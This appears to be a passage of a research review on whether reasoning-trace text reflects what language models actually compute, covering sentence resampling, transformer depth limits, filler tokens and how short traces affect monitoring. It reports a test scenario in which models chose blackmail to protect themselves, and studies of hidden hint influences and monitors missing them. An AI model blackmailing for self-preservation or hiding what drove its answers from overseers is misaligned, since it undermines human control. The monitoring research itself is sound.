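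Another experiment suggests that the score reflects a real difference inside the model. The researchers subtracted the average activations for steps with a score of zero from those for high-scoring steps, then added the resulting direction to the activations of faulty steps that the model had ignored. This made the model's answer wrong in 14% to 60% of cases, depending on the model and the problems. Adding a direction derived from deleting steps in an intact trace did so in only 2% to 11%. The same method also restored the right answer in up to about 51% of cases where a model had ignored a correct check after faulty working.

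### Writing the rest of the trace again

A test of how much the answer depends on a sentence includes that sentence's effect on later text only if the model writes the later text again. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) did this in *Thought Anchors*, using DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B and ten MATH problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time. They took one correct and one incorrect trace for each problem. The traces averaged 144 sentences, and each sentence was tested as follows.

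1. Keep the text before the sentence and have the model write a new continuation 100 times.
2. Do the same with the sentence left in place.
3. From the first set, keep only the continuations that begin with a sentence of different meaning.
4. Compare the final answers in the two sets.

The importance of sentence Sᵢ is

D_KL[ p(A′ | Tᵢ ≉ Sᵢ) ‖ p(A) ]

Tᵢ is the replacement sentence, A′ is the answer that follows it, and A is the answer that follows the original sentence. The sign ≉ means that the two sentences differ in meaning. The result is zero if A′ and A have the same distribution.

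In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first reasoned that five base-16 digits at four binary digits each make 20. The right answer is 19, because the first digit, 6, is 110 in binary and needs only three. In sentence 13, the model wrote that it would convert the number to decimal and then to binary, and the share of continuations that ended in the right answer rose sharply. Forcing the model to answer at that point did not reveal this rise, because it could not yet give the right answer without doing the conversion.

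Bogdan and colleagues sorted the sentences by function and compared the two methods. Forced answers changed most after calculations, but with resampling, the most important sentences were plans and expressions of uncertainty, including backtracking. Resampling gave a similar result for a second model, R1-Distill-Llama-8B.

The resampling score measures whether a particular sentence changed the course of the reasoning, so a sentence can score low even when the answer depends on the calculation in it. If the model replaces "3 × 24 = 72" with another sentence, it will probably do the multiplication a line later and reach the same answer.

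In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) dealt with this by resampling until the removed content no longer came back. They studied four reasoning models in a test scenario where a model can blackmail a man by threatening to reveal an affair. With the original measure, all kinds of sentence looked about equally important. Once the researchers excluded traces in which the content returned, plans had the larger effects. Statements of self-preservation, such as that the model's survival came first, disappeared after one to four attempts and had almost no effect on whether the model chose blackmail.

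Macar and colleagues also inserted sentences meant to discourage blackmail. Sentences written by hand or taken from other traces usually had little effect, but suitable sentences that the model itself had generated at that point sometimes eliminated the blackmail entirely. A model may ignore or correct text that doesn't fit its own reasoning. If the same happens in mathematics, testing steps by altering their numbers would make some of them look less important than they are.

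### Removing one sentence at a time

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, used a simpler test that also works on commercial models. They asked 16 models to reason step by step in their replies, on up to six tasks, and split each reply into sentences. They then gave the model the question again with one sentence missing, or with only one sentence, and asked for an answer:

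score = necessity × (1 − sufficiency)

Necessity is the share of sentences whose removal changes the answer, and sufficiency is the share that lead to the original answer on their own. A score near 1 should mean that the answer depends on every step and that no single step is enough to produce it.

| Model | Film reviews: necessity | Film reviews: sufficiency | GSM8K: necessity | GSM8K: sufficiency |
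|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.1% | 98.2% | 8.8% | 80.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14.8% | 91.4% | 4.8% | 88.7% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 16.5% | 79.5% | 1.4% | 90.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 39.8% | 44.3% | 91.3% | 5.7% |
| o4-mini | 88.3% | 1.6% | 87.5% | 1.7% |

Basu and Chakraborty conclude that most models write decorative reasoning, and that reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks makes the answer depend on the steps. Both conclusions are doubtful. GPT-5.4 was given the question each time, so it may have solved the problem again without using the remaining sentences. The test also can't examine GPT-5.4's hidden reasoning trace, which is separate from its replies.

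The high scores are harder to believe. The film reviews are either positive or negative, so guessing would match o4-mini's original answer about half the time. Yet when given the review and one of its own sentences, o4-mini repeated that answer only 1.6% of the time. This could be because blank or unreadable replies were counted as changed answers. Fixing a similar error in the program that reads answers cut Claude Opus's necessity score on news topics from 73% to 3.5%. The DeepSeek model in the table also learned from another model's outputs, so it is weak evidence for an effect of reinforcement learning.

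They also argue that redundant derivations can't explain GPT-5.4's low necessity, but this argument misreads an inequality. They reason that if a model has k independent routes to an answer, necessity is at most 1/k, so a necessity of 0.1% would require at least 1,000 routes. The inequality implies at most 1,000 routes, and two are enough to bring necessity down to zero, as in the pens problem.

Three models with low necessity on ordinary tasks had a necessity of 28% to 35% on invented reviews with conflicting signals, such as terrible acting in a beautiful story. Removing one sentence can change the overall judgment of such a review, whereas in a plainly negative review the remaining sentences all support the same judgment.

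### Plans, calculations, checks and restatements

The measures agree that influence is uneven, but they highlight different kinds of sentence.

| Measure | Text after the tested sentence | Kinds of sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Forced answers, Bogdan and colleagues | Deleted | Calculations have the largest effect |
| True Thinking Score, Zhao and colleagues | Deleted | Calculations make up most of the low-scoring steps |
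| Resampling, Bogdan and colleagues | Written again | Plans and backtracking matter most, final statements of the answer least |
| Repeated resampling, Macar and colleagues | Written again without the removed content | Plans matter more than self-preservation |

The first two rows can both be true. Calculations were the most common kind of sentence in Bogdan and colleagues' traces, at about a third of the total. A few can supply the number the answer needs while many others repeat or confirm a known result. Zhao and colleagues also found checks and restatements among the low-scoring steps, but we can't tell which kind is most often decorative without knowing how common each kind is in the full traces.

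Forced answers and resampling disagree because they measure different things. In the base-16 problem, the model's decision to convert the number led to the calculations that produced 19. The decision explains why the model changed its answer, but a reader has to check the calculations to know whether the answer is correct.

Some influences are spread over many sentences. Macar and colleagues took 40 multiple-choice questions on which a hint had led DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B to a wrong answer without appearing in the trace. They copied the first part of each trace into a prompt without the hint and let the model continue. As they copied more sentences, the model chose the hinted answer more often, usually with no sudden jump at any one sentence, so a supervisor would probably not find a single decisive sentence in such a trace. Across their traces, the word "Wait" was 30% less common when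 the prompt contained a hint.

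## Which steps can a model carry out without writing them?

A model can recall a fact, combine it with another and do a few arithmetic operations before it writes anything. It usually has to write out a long chain of steps in which each step needs the result of the one before, because each token passes through a fixed number of layers. Within that limit, the steps a model can leave out depend on its training and vary widely between models.

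### Why long chains need written steps

Theorists treat one run of a transformer, the network design behind most language models, as a circuit of simple gates in layers. A longer text makes the circuit wider but not deeper. Without written steps, a transformer can solve only problems in the class TC⁰, which are those that fixed-depth circuits can solve with AND, OR, NOT and majority gates, which allow counting. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), a survey, notes that essentially all known results agree on this limit.

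Adding a long list of numbers stays within the limit, because a circuit can work on the whole list at once. Tracking five cups through a long series of shuffles probably exceeds it, since nobody has found a fixed-depth circuit for the task and most theorists believe none exists.

*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows how the limit on what a transformer can compute rises with the number of steps it writes.

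| Written steps, for an input of length n | What transformers can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | At most slightly more |
| Proportional to n | Anything that requires tracking a fixed number of possible states, such as the order of the cups |
| Polynomial in n | Exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time |

Their central result is

TIME(t) ⊆ CoT(t)

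TIME(t) is the set of problems that a simple computer can solve in t steps, and CoT(t) is the set that transformers can solve with t written tokens. Each written token can stand in for one step of a computer program, so CoT(t) includes TIME(t). Merrill and Sabharwal found no concrete problem for which a logarithmic number of written tokens would help.

*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion by counting gates. A transformer of fixed depth that writes T steps can solve any problem that a circuit of T gates can solve.

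These theorems describe what some ideal transformer could do as inputs grow without limit, not how many steps a particular model can carry out in one run.

He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, measured that number in small transformers trained from scratch. Each problem was a list of rearrangements of five objects, drawn from a set of 60 such rearrangements, and the model had to name the single rearrangement with the same effect as the whole list. Models that wrote the running result after every item solved lists of up to 128 items without error. When the researchers replaced those written results with filler tokens, random tokens or a fixed template, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%, about the same as the 1.7% expected from guessing.

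Without writing intermediate results, a model with two layers could follow about 8 items, one with four layers about 30, and one with eight layers about 110. He et al. call these sequential steps, but a network can do the work in fewer rounds by combining neighboring items in pairs, then combining the pairs, and so on. This way, 30 items need only five rounds and 110 need seven.

Training can fail even when a model has more than enough layers for the task. He and colleagues also trained models to write only some of the running results, so each written result had to cover several items. All of these models performed at chance. Yet a four-layer model can follow about 30 items in one run, so a lack of depth can't explain why it failed to combine two or three.

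### How much serial work fits between two tokens

Opaque serial depth, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated for Gemma 3, counts the consecutive operations between one readable point, such as a written token, and the next. Multiplying two numbers counts as one operation. Adding up n numbers counts as about log₂ n, because a circuit can add them in pairs. Sheffield and colleagues use slightly different rules and give an approximation for an ordinary transformer:

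depth ≈ L · (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17)

L is the number of layers, d is the number of values the model keeps for each token, and S is the number of tokens in the text. The brackets mean rounding up. An imaginary model with 60 layers and 8,192 values per token, processing a text of 131,072 tokens, has a depth of 60 · (52 + 17 + 17) = 5,160. Another layer would add 86 operations to the depth, and doubling the text would add 60.

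A much larger model is therefore only somewhat deeper. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' limit is 4,490 operations for the 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model, which is more than a third of their limit for the 27-billion-parameter one. Their software gave a limit of only 4,096 operations for a design with 91 billion parameters and 28 layers. Sheffield and colleagues, using their own count, found no open reasoning model above 17,000.

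These figures don't measure the number of reasoning steps. A single multiplication in a word problem may take a model many elementary operations, depending on the method it has learned. Sheffield and colleagues attribute DeepSeek-V4-Pro's high figure to long chains of very small calculations, and regard this as a flaw in their definition of the measure.

A model's depth also depends on which intermediate states count as readable. Google's DiffusionGemma produces a block of text and revises it over several rounds. According to *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026), its depth is up to 28.6 times that of the corresponding Gemma 4 model if the states between rounds are unreadable, but only 1.1 times if they are readable.

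### What filler tokens can add

Filler tokens, such as a row of dots, let a model do more computation in parallel but don't increase the number of sequential steps it can carry out. The model computes a separate set of internal states at each dot, and later positions can use those states. But the dot is the same token whatever the model computed there, so it doesn't bring any result back to the first layer.

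Lanham and colleagues (2023) replaced their chat assistant's written reasoning with dots and found no gain over answering immediately, so the extra tokens alone didn't explain why written reasoning helped. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) notes the same result for Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 on common benchmarks, then shows that a transformer can learn to use the dots.

They trained a model with 34 million parameters and four layers on a puzzle called 3SUM, which asks whether any three items in a list add up to zero in each column, ignoring carries. For the list 01, 10, 73 and 27, the answer is yes, because 1 + 7 + 2 and 0 + 3 + 7 both end in 0. A written solution can list the six pairwise sums and look for a third item that cancels one of them. None of the six sums depends on another, so the model can compute each at a different dot and check them all in a later layer.

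The model reached 100% accuracy with dots, but without them it failed on the longer lists even after five times as much training. It learned to use the dots only when its training data also included written solutions with parallel steps, meaning steps that didn't depend on earlier results. Written solutions in which later steps depended on earlier results didn't work.

*Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (2025) shows that blank tokens let a fixed-depth transformer solve more problems, though not as many as written reasoning does. *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (2025) shows that with enough blank tokens, transformers can solve everything in TC⁰ and nothing beyond it. These theoretical results mean that blank tokens can help a model do many calculations in parallel, but can't replace an arbitrarily long chain of written steps.

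Some later models benefit from filler without special training. Jang, Yang and Augenstein (2025), in *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time*, inserted spaces, dots, line breaks and other symbols into prompts for models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. On multiple-choice questions, the smallest model gained up to 12.4 points, while the larger ones gained much less. With more than 1,024 added tokens, accuracy fell to between 20% and 30% in almost all cases, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

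Jang and colleagues suggest that the extra room makes up for a small model's lack of parameters. The filler may also have changed which option letter a weak model prefers. Reordering the options, as Bentham and colleagues did, would help distinguish these explanations.

### Intermediate values at the filler positions

Accuracy alone can't show what a model does with the filler, so Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, also examined the internal states of two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. Neither had been trained with reinforcement learning to write out its reasoning. Each prompt contained five solved examples with filler, then a new question, more filler and the word "Answer:".

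| Task | Example | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-fact addition | Mozart's age at death plus 93 | 54% → 72% | not reported |
| Two-fact addition | Atomic number of tungsten plus that of carbon | 21% → 24% | 27% → 36% |
| Letter position | Last letter of the capital of Haryana, in India | 61% → 70% | 69% → 75% |
| System of equations | ab = 51, da = 2ab − 21, find 3da − 79 | 31% → 61% | 18% → 36% |

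Dots, counting and the alphabet worked about equally well as filler on one-fact addition, but accuracy was about 10 points lower with scrambled sequences. Filler before the question didn't help. On two-fact addition, filler corrected about 9% of DeepSeek's answers but raised its accuracy by only 3 points, so it must also have turned many right answers wrong.

Filler also helped Kimi K2.5, a reasoning model, when the researchers left its reasoning trace empty. Its accuracy rose from 39% to 48% on two-fact addition and from 31% to 46% on the equations. The model could also write the filler itself, and did so as asked in 71% of attempts. In those attempts, 25 counting tokens raised its accuracy on the equations from 28.7% to 45.8%.

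Brauer and colleagues looked for intermediate values using the logit lens, which reads a model's internal activations as words. For tungsten and carbon, these values are the atomic numbers 74 and 6 and their sum, 80. Across the two-fact questions, the first fact appeared most strongly at the first few dots and the second at later ones. When the model answered correctly, the sum appeared in the last layers just before the answer.

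When the model answered wrongly, both facts were still present but the sum was missing. Brauer and colleagues conclude that the model recalled the facts but failed to add them. The missing sum is weak evidence by itself, because the last layers before a wrong answer should contain the wrong number. The presence of both facts is stronger evidence, because it makes it unlikely that the model failed to recall them.

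The equations show that a model can also carry out a short serial chain without writing it. The example in the table runs from 51 through 102, 81 and 243 to the answer, 164. Without filler, DeepSeek formed such values one after another in successive layers at the answer position. With dots, the values appeared in the same order of layers but were spread across the dots. When the model wrote out its reasoning, each value appeared just before the model wrote it. The dots therefore seem to have given the model more room for the calculation it usually does in one run, although this comparison covers only one task.

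Brauer and colleagues then tested whether the answer depended on these states. They took 500 pairs of one-fact questions with the same added number but different facts, and copied the states at the 100 dots from the first question in each pair into the second. This moved the first question's answer from 96th to 11th among the tokens the model might write in response to the second question, and the model gave that answer 13% of the time.

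On the equations, a similar transplant moved the other question's answer from 236th place to 15th. It changed 34.7% of the model's answers, but only 6.4% became the other question's answer. The states at the dots influence the answer, but the model also uses other information, such as the question.

The position of each fact mattered as well. On two-fact questions with 50 dots, copying only the 12 positions where the first fact was most often visible had 93% of the effect of copying the whole filler region. Copying the other 41 positions had little effect.

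The researchers also tried to recover the hidden values without knowing them in advance.

1. Apply the logit lens at every filler position, in the second half of the layers.
2. Subtract the average across questions, which removes tokens that appear regardless of the question.
3. Add up the remaining scores and keep the 50 highest-scoring tokens.
4. Show the list to another language model, without the question or the answer, and ask what the first model was thinking about.

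With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the second model, the right values were among its top two guesses for 82% to 94% of the questions that the first model had answered correctly. Without a second model, the right values were the top two entries of the relevant type in 35% to 85% of cases.

The higher figures partly reflect good guessing. On DeepSeek's two-fact questions, Sonnet found both numbers 82% of the time. When the researchers replaced those numbers in the list with random ones, Sonnet still named both correct numbers 39% of the time, presumably because the list also contained words such as the names of elements. The equations offer no such clues. For them, the value came directly from the list in 82% of cases, and Sonnet's guessing added almost nothing.

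### Gains that don't come from the question

Filler can also raise accuracy without helping the model calculate. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) tests 13 models with filler on synthetic tasks and reports gains of up to 13 points. The table gives results for six of the models, with the numbers from 1 to 100 as filler. The arithmetic problems have five to seven nested operations, such as ((1 + 3) − (15 % 7)) · 2, where % gives the remainder.

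| Model | Nested arithmetic | Four-digit multiplication |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8% → 57.0% | 71.8% → 81.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0% → 61.7% | 96.0% → 97.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5% → 32.7% | 70.6% → 77.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 13.6% → 14.1% | 77.0% → 82.7% |
| GLM-5 | 11.9% → 13.4% | 42.2% → 39.2% |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.0% → 9.7% | 69.6% → 69.2% |

None of the seven open models gained more than 1.5 points on the nested arithmetic, though several gained on multiplication. Claude Opus 4.6 seemed to gain 30 points on the arithmetic, but it wrote out its reasoning in about 90% of its responses. The researchers discarded those, which probably left mostly the easier problems. Opus 4.5 scored about ten points higher in a test that allowed the same flaw than in one that prevented it from reasoning in writing.

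The effect also depended on the type of filler. For Qwen3-235B, random numbers and the digits of pi lowered multiplication accuracy when the prompt contained no solved examples, but raised it when there were ten. Animal names reduced Qwen3.5-397B's accuracy from 90.6% to almost zero because the model stopped giving short answers and wrote at length. That drop is weak evidence about the model's ability to multiply.

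With no solved examples in the prompt, filler made of counting tokens raised Qwen3-235B's multiplication accuracy from 57.3% to 60.9%. Baherwani and colleagues then blocked the filler positions from receiving any information from the earlier text, including the question, so the filler couldn't have contained any work on it. Accuracy was still 60.7%. They suggest that the filler may have shifted the model's attention or changed the positions of the other tokens.

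Models may still calculate at filler positions in other cases. Repeating the word "pause" after the question raised Claude Opus 4.5's multiplication accuracy by 8.9 points, but repeating it before the question raised accuracy by only 1.6 points. The model reads from left to right, so it couldn't process the question at the earlier pauses. An improvement in accuracy alone doesn't show that the model worked on the question at the filler positions. Brauer and colleagues' transplants are stronger evidence because they changed answers by moving information about particular questions.

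### Recalling a fact about a fact

Models can sometimes look up one fact and use it to find another without writing down the first. Asked to name the mother of the singer of "Superstition", a model might first identify the singer as Stevie Wonder and then recall his mother's name. According to Brauer and colleagues' summary of earlier work, Sohee Yang and colleagues (2024) found that models identify the singer internally on such questions, but found weaker evidence for the second lookup. A correct answer alone doesn't show that a model did both lookups, since it might have learned a direct link between the song and the mother.

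Eden Biran and colleagues (2024) found a likely reason for some of the failures. The model identified the singer in early layers and looked up the second fact in later ones. If it identifies the singer too late, it has few layers left for the second lookup. When Biran and colleagues copied a state from a later layer back into an earlier one, the model corrected up to 66% of its wrong answers. Writing "Stevie Wonder" would have a similar effect, because the name would pass through all the layers again.

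Filler seems to help with such chains as well. Brauer and colleagues cite an experiment by Ryan Greenblatt in which 300 counting tokens raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on questions with three linked facts from 18% to 34%.

### Familiar and unfamiliar steps

Models differ widely in how many arithmetic steps they can carry out without writing them. On Baherwani and colleagues' nested arithmetic problems, accuracy without filler or written reasoning ranged from 11.0% for Qwen3-235B to 99.8% for GPT-5.5. The GPT-5.5 score may be too high, because the researchers couldn't fully prevent the model from writing out its reasoning and discarded the responses in which it did. They also found that most models could solve more than 90% of three-digit multiplication problems without written steps, but even the leading models failed on five-digit problems.

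Models can also fail to carry out short chains of steps without writing them if the steps are unfamiliar. He and colleagues gave Qwen3 models their rearrangement problem in ordinary language, as a series of rotations of an object. The prompt listed the result of every rotation from every starting position. With only four rotations, Qwen3-32B was right 62% of the time with its full trace, but no Qwen3 model exceeded 3% without one.

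A lack of depth probably does not explain this failure. The models did just as badly on versions of the problem that a fixed-depth circuit can solve at any length, and a two-layer transformer trained for the task could follow eight items. The Qwen3 models had probably never learned to apply a new table of rules several times in a single run. Models therefore tend not to write out recalled facts and short, familiar calculations, but they may need to write out the steps when applying new rules, even in a short problem.

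### Training that removes written steps

Training can teach a model to carry out steps without writing them. Yuntian Deng and colleagues (2024) started with a model that wrote out its reasoning and removed more and more of the steps as training continued. According to Baherwani and colleagues, the model eventually solved more than half of the GSM8K word problems with no visible reasoning. Deng's group had earlier trained a model to reproduce another model's reasoning across its own layers, without writing it down.

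Such a model still answers in one run, so its depth limit is unchanged. He and colleagues point out that this kind of training cannot remove every step from a problem that needs a long serial chain. But most grade-school problems are far from that limit, so a developer could train a model to skip many of their steps.

Sheffield and colleagues' measure depends on the design of the network, so this change doesn't affect it. In the pens problem, a model that writes 57 and a copy trained to go straight from 72 to 19 would have the same depth. But in a latent-reasoning model, a thousand hidden steps would multiply the depth by a thousand.

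## Does a tight budget leave steps out of the written reasoning?

A tight budget can remove steps that a reader needs, but often it only shortens the wording. The gaps tend to be larger on hard questions. A very short trace may also omit an outside influence on the answer, such as a misleading remark in the prompt.

### Three ways a trace gets shorter

A reasoning trace can stop before the end, state the same steps in fewer words, or omit some steps. The pens problem shows what a reader loses in each case.

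| Cause | Trace | What the reader loses |
|---|---|---|
| None (full trace) | "Three boxes of 24 pens make 3 × 24 = 72. Giving away 15 leaves 72 − 15 = 57. Shared among three people, that is 57 ÷ 3 = 19 each." | Nothing |
| Early stop | "Three boxes of 24 pens make 3 × 24 = 72. Giving" | Everything after the cut |
| Fewer words | "3 × 24 = 72; 72 − 15 = 57; 57 ÷ 3 = 19" | What the numbers stand for |
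| Missing steps | "72, so 19" | The 57, and how the model got from 72 to 19 |

The trace in the second row is visibly unfinished. The one in the last row looks complete, although the model must have calculated the 57 without writing it down or found the answer some other way. A model may also skip a step entirely, such as checking that 3 × 19 + 15 = 72. The trace then accurately records what the model did, but the answer is less reliable.

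Missing steps matter most when the answer is wrong. A reader can find the mistake if a model writes "72 − 15 = 54" before answering 18, but if the model writes only "72, so 18", the reader can't tell whether the subtraction or the division went wrong.

Neither the token count nor the accuracy shows whether a model shortened the wording or left out steps.

### Brevity prompts and token complexity

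An instruction to be brief, such as the budget TALE states in its prompts, leaves the choice of what to omit to the model. Lee, Che and Peng (2025), in *How Well do LLMs Compress Their Own Chain-of-Thought?*, compared 31 prompts on three sets of mathematics problems. Some prompts limited the number of words, letters, tokens or steps, and others specified a style. The models were ordinary chat models that write their working in the reply. The table shows accuracy on the mathematics questions in MMLU-Pro, with the average number of tokens in brackets.

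| Instruction | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give only the final answer | 42% (10) | 48% (8) | 43% (20) |
| Think step by step | 81% (586) | 81% (324) | 74% (552) |
| Be concise | 80% (415) | 78% (227) | 77% (443) |
| Use only numbers or equations | 79% (222) | 77% (130) | 63% (304) |
| Do not use proper grammar | 79% (189) | 77% (173) | 68% (217) |
| Use only bullet points | 75% (185) | 76% (167) | 70% (194) |

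When GPT-4o wrote its reasoning in bad grammar, it used about a third of its usual tokens and lost two points of accuracy. Lee and colleagues plotted accuracy against length, and most of the prompts fell close to a single curve. They concluded that the length of the reasoning affects accuracy far more than its form does.

To explain the curve, they proposed that each question has a token complexity, the smallest number of tokens with which a given model can solve it. If t is the length of a reply and τ is the token complexity of the question, then

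reply is correct = 1[t ≥ τ]

On one MATH-500 question, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered correctly when its reply was longer than about 53 tokens and incorrectly when it was shorter, with two exceptions among the 31 prompts.

To test the idea, Lee and colleagues chose the threshold for each question that best separated its right replies from its wrong ones. On average, these thresholds classified 90% to 97% of replies correctly. Testing each threshold on the same replies used to choose it raises this score, and so do easy questions. If a model solves a question with 30 of the 31 prompts, a threshold below the shortest reply labels every reply as right and is correct 97% of the time.

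The table also suggests that the form of the reasoning matters more for some models than for others. Llama did better with 194 tokens of bullet points than with 304 tokens of numbers and equations. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that weaker models fit the curve less well on harder problems.

Token complexity is useful for estimating how many tokens a model could save. Lee and colleagues calculate that GPT-4o could average 172 tokens on MATH-500 if it used only as many as each question needed, compared with 635 for ordinary step-by-step working and 505 when asked to be concise. But a threshold of 53 tokens doesn't show which steps those tokens contain, or whether the model did other steps without writing them down.

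Newer models also seem to need a minimum length of reasoning, at least on problems that grow with the input. *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) describes tests of GPT-5.2 on three such problems, including deciding whether a path connects two points in a network. With reasoning turned off, accuracy soon fell to chance as the problems grew. At every other effort setting, accuracy was nearly perfect, and the number of reasoning tokens rose roughly in line with the size of the problem.

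### Five words per step

A prompt can also limit the length of each step and leave the number of steps open. In *Chain of Draft* (2025), Xu, Xie and colleagues asked models to think step by step using at most five words per step, but did not enforce the limit. The prompt also contained solved examples with short drafts the researchers wrote by hand. For a problem in which a boy had 20 lollipops, gave some away and has 12 left, the draft is "20 − x = 12; x = 20 − 12 = 8".

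| Task | Model | Ordinary step-by-step working | Five-word drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) | GPT-4o | 95.4% (205 tokens) | 91.1% (44) |
| GSM8K | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 95.8% (190) | 91.4% (40) |
| Questions about dates | GPT-4o | 90.2% (76) | 88.1% (30) |
| Questions about dates | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 87.0% (173) | 89.7% (31) |
| Questions about sports | GPT-4o | 95.9% (29) | 98.3% (15) |
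| Questions about sports | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 93.2% (189) | 97.3% (14) |

On GSM8K, the drafts saved about 80% of the tokens but roughly doubled the number of errors. Without written reasoning, the two models scored only 53.3% and 64.6%, so a draft of roughly 40 tokens provided most of the benefit of reasoning in writing. On the other tasks, accuracy usually rose. The method is meant to keep every step and shorten only the wording, as in the lollipop example. Xu, Xie and colleagues measured accuracy and length, but not whether the models' drafts included every step.

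The solved examples were essential. Without them, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote more, about 74 tokens per reply, yet its GSM8K accuracy fell to 65.5%. This is hard to reconcile with a fixed token threshold for each question, since the longer replies did much worse than the 40-token drafts. The content of those tokens must matter too. The researchers suspect that models see too few drafts of this kind in training to write good ones without examples. In four models with fewer than about three billion parameters, drafts lowered GSM8K accuracy by 8 to 27 points even with examples.

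### Terse replies from newer models

In *CAVEWOMAN* (2026), Adeyemi, Rossi and Dernoncourt tested eight models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, using instructions to omit progressively more kinds of words. The mildest instruction produced a telegraphic style without articles, prepositions or conjunctions. It reduced the cost of replies on all five question sets for GPT-4o and the two Claude models, but on only two for GPT-5.4. Most of GPT-5.4's cost came from hidden reasoning tokens, so asking for a terse reply may do little to shorten the hidden reasoning.

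Adeyemi and colleagues also used a language model to check whether each telegraphic reply and the same model's full reply implied each other. For the six models they classed as non-reasoning, 51.9% of telegraphic replies gave the right answer but failed this check. A reply can fail without losing a step, so this figure isn't the share of replies that left one out. For example, "72 − 15 = 57" contains the whole subtraction but doesn't imply that a teacher gave away 15 pens, so it would not match a full sentence that says so.

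Some apparent gains in accuracy came from the grading. Gemma 4 E4B seemed to improve by 35 points on science and mathematics questions when it wrote tersely, but the grading program found an answer in only 49% of its full replies, compared with 88% of its terse ones.

Some models write tersely without being asked. *Capable yet Parsimonious* (2026) compares reasoning excerpts from GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 on the same problems. Astra wrote the fewest intermediate calculations. One of its arithmetic checks was little more than the word "verify", a fraction and "yes". A reader can see the reported result, but not how the model did the check or whether it did one at all.

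### What a reader can still follow

The coverage score of Emmons and colleagues, which grades from 0 to 4 whether a trace contains the reasoning a reader needs, is a more direct way to look for missing steps. They pair it with a legibility score, also from 0 to 4, for whether an unaided person can understand the text. Their grading instructions include examples for a right triangle with legs of 3 and 4:

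| Trace | Legibility | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Names the Pythagorean theorem and shows all the arithmetic | 4 | 4 |
| Shows all the arithmetic but doesn't name the theorem | 4 | 3 |
| "I must compute sqrt(25) = 5." | 4 | 2 |
| Complete reasoning in German, for a question in English | 0 | 4 |

The third trace is readable, so a reader who judged it by its clarity would not notice that half the reasoning is missing. The second trace loses a point for a missing explanation, so a low coverage score does not always mean that a calculation is missing.

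Emmons and colleagues tested the grader by removing important steps or whole paragraphs from good traces. Coverage scores fell, while legibility scores for the remaining text often stayed high. They then tested five reasoning models at their normal length. All five scored at least 97% of the maximum for legibility, slightly above most of their coverage scores. There were few gaps, but DeepSeek-R1 sometimes left out most of the calculations, and Qwen3-235B sometimes seemed to guess at a crucial step without marking it as a guess.

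Emmons and colleagues did not vary the length of the traces. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, provide a comparison from training. They rewarded gpt-oss-120b for short correct answers and graded its traces by the geometric mean of the two scores:

combined score = √(legibility × coverage)

After 200 rounds of training, the average fell from 3.96 to 3.87 on MMLU-Pro, from 3.87 to 3.63 on AIME problems and from 3.79 to 3.48 on GPQA Diamond. The drop on GPQA Diamond was more than three times the drop on MMLU-Pro.

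Much of the missing content took little space to restore. Anwar and colleagues again trained the model whose reasoning had been shortened, this time rewarding traces that were informative about the output. This restored 56% of the lost score on GPQA and kept 80% of the token savings. In *Accordion-Thinking* (2026), where a model summarizes each stretch of its own reasoning, two annotators found that only one of 20 summaries had lost critical information. The sample is small, but it also suggests that a short text can keep the important steps.

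Even a perfect coverage score doesn't show which steps in a trace produced the answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reports that the influential steps can be identified fairly easily from the text when the answer is wrong, but hardly at all when it is right.

### Influences that short traces leave out

A supervisor may need to know why a model chose its answer as well as how it calculated it. In *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025), Melody Guan and colleagues at OpenAI developed a test for this. The experimenter adds something to the prompt that can change the answer, and a monitor, usually another language model, reads the trace to judge whether it did. The score combines how often the monitor catches a real influence with how often it correctly finds none.

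In *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026) used this test on three small reasoning models they had trained to write shorter traces. One of their methods, L1, teaches a model to follow a token budget in the prompt, so they could give the same trained model budgets of 512, 1,000 and 3,000 tokens. Any difference between those results comes from the budget.

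The effect depended on the kind of influence. In one set of tasks, the prompt revealed the user's views, and the monitor had to detect whether the model had tailored its answer to them. Traces up to 70% shorter than the original model's hardly affected the monitor's score, which never fell by more than 0.08. Even the shortest traces began by summarizing the user's profile and linked the answer to it.

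In the other set, the researchers added a misleading sentence to 150 medical questions, such as a claim that most of the user's colleagues favored a particular wrong option. At 512 tokens, the score fell by more than 0.2 for all three models. For Qwen3-4B, it fell from 0.87 to 0.62, with smaller losses at the larger budgets.

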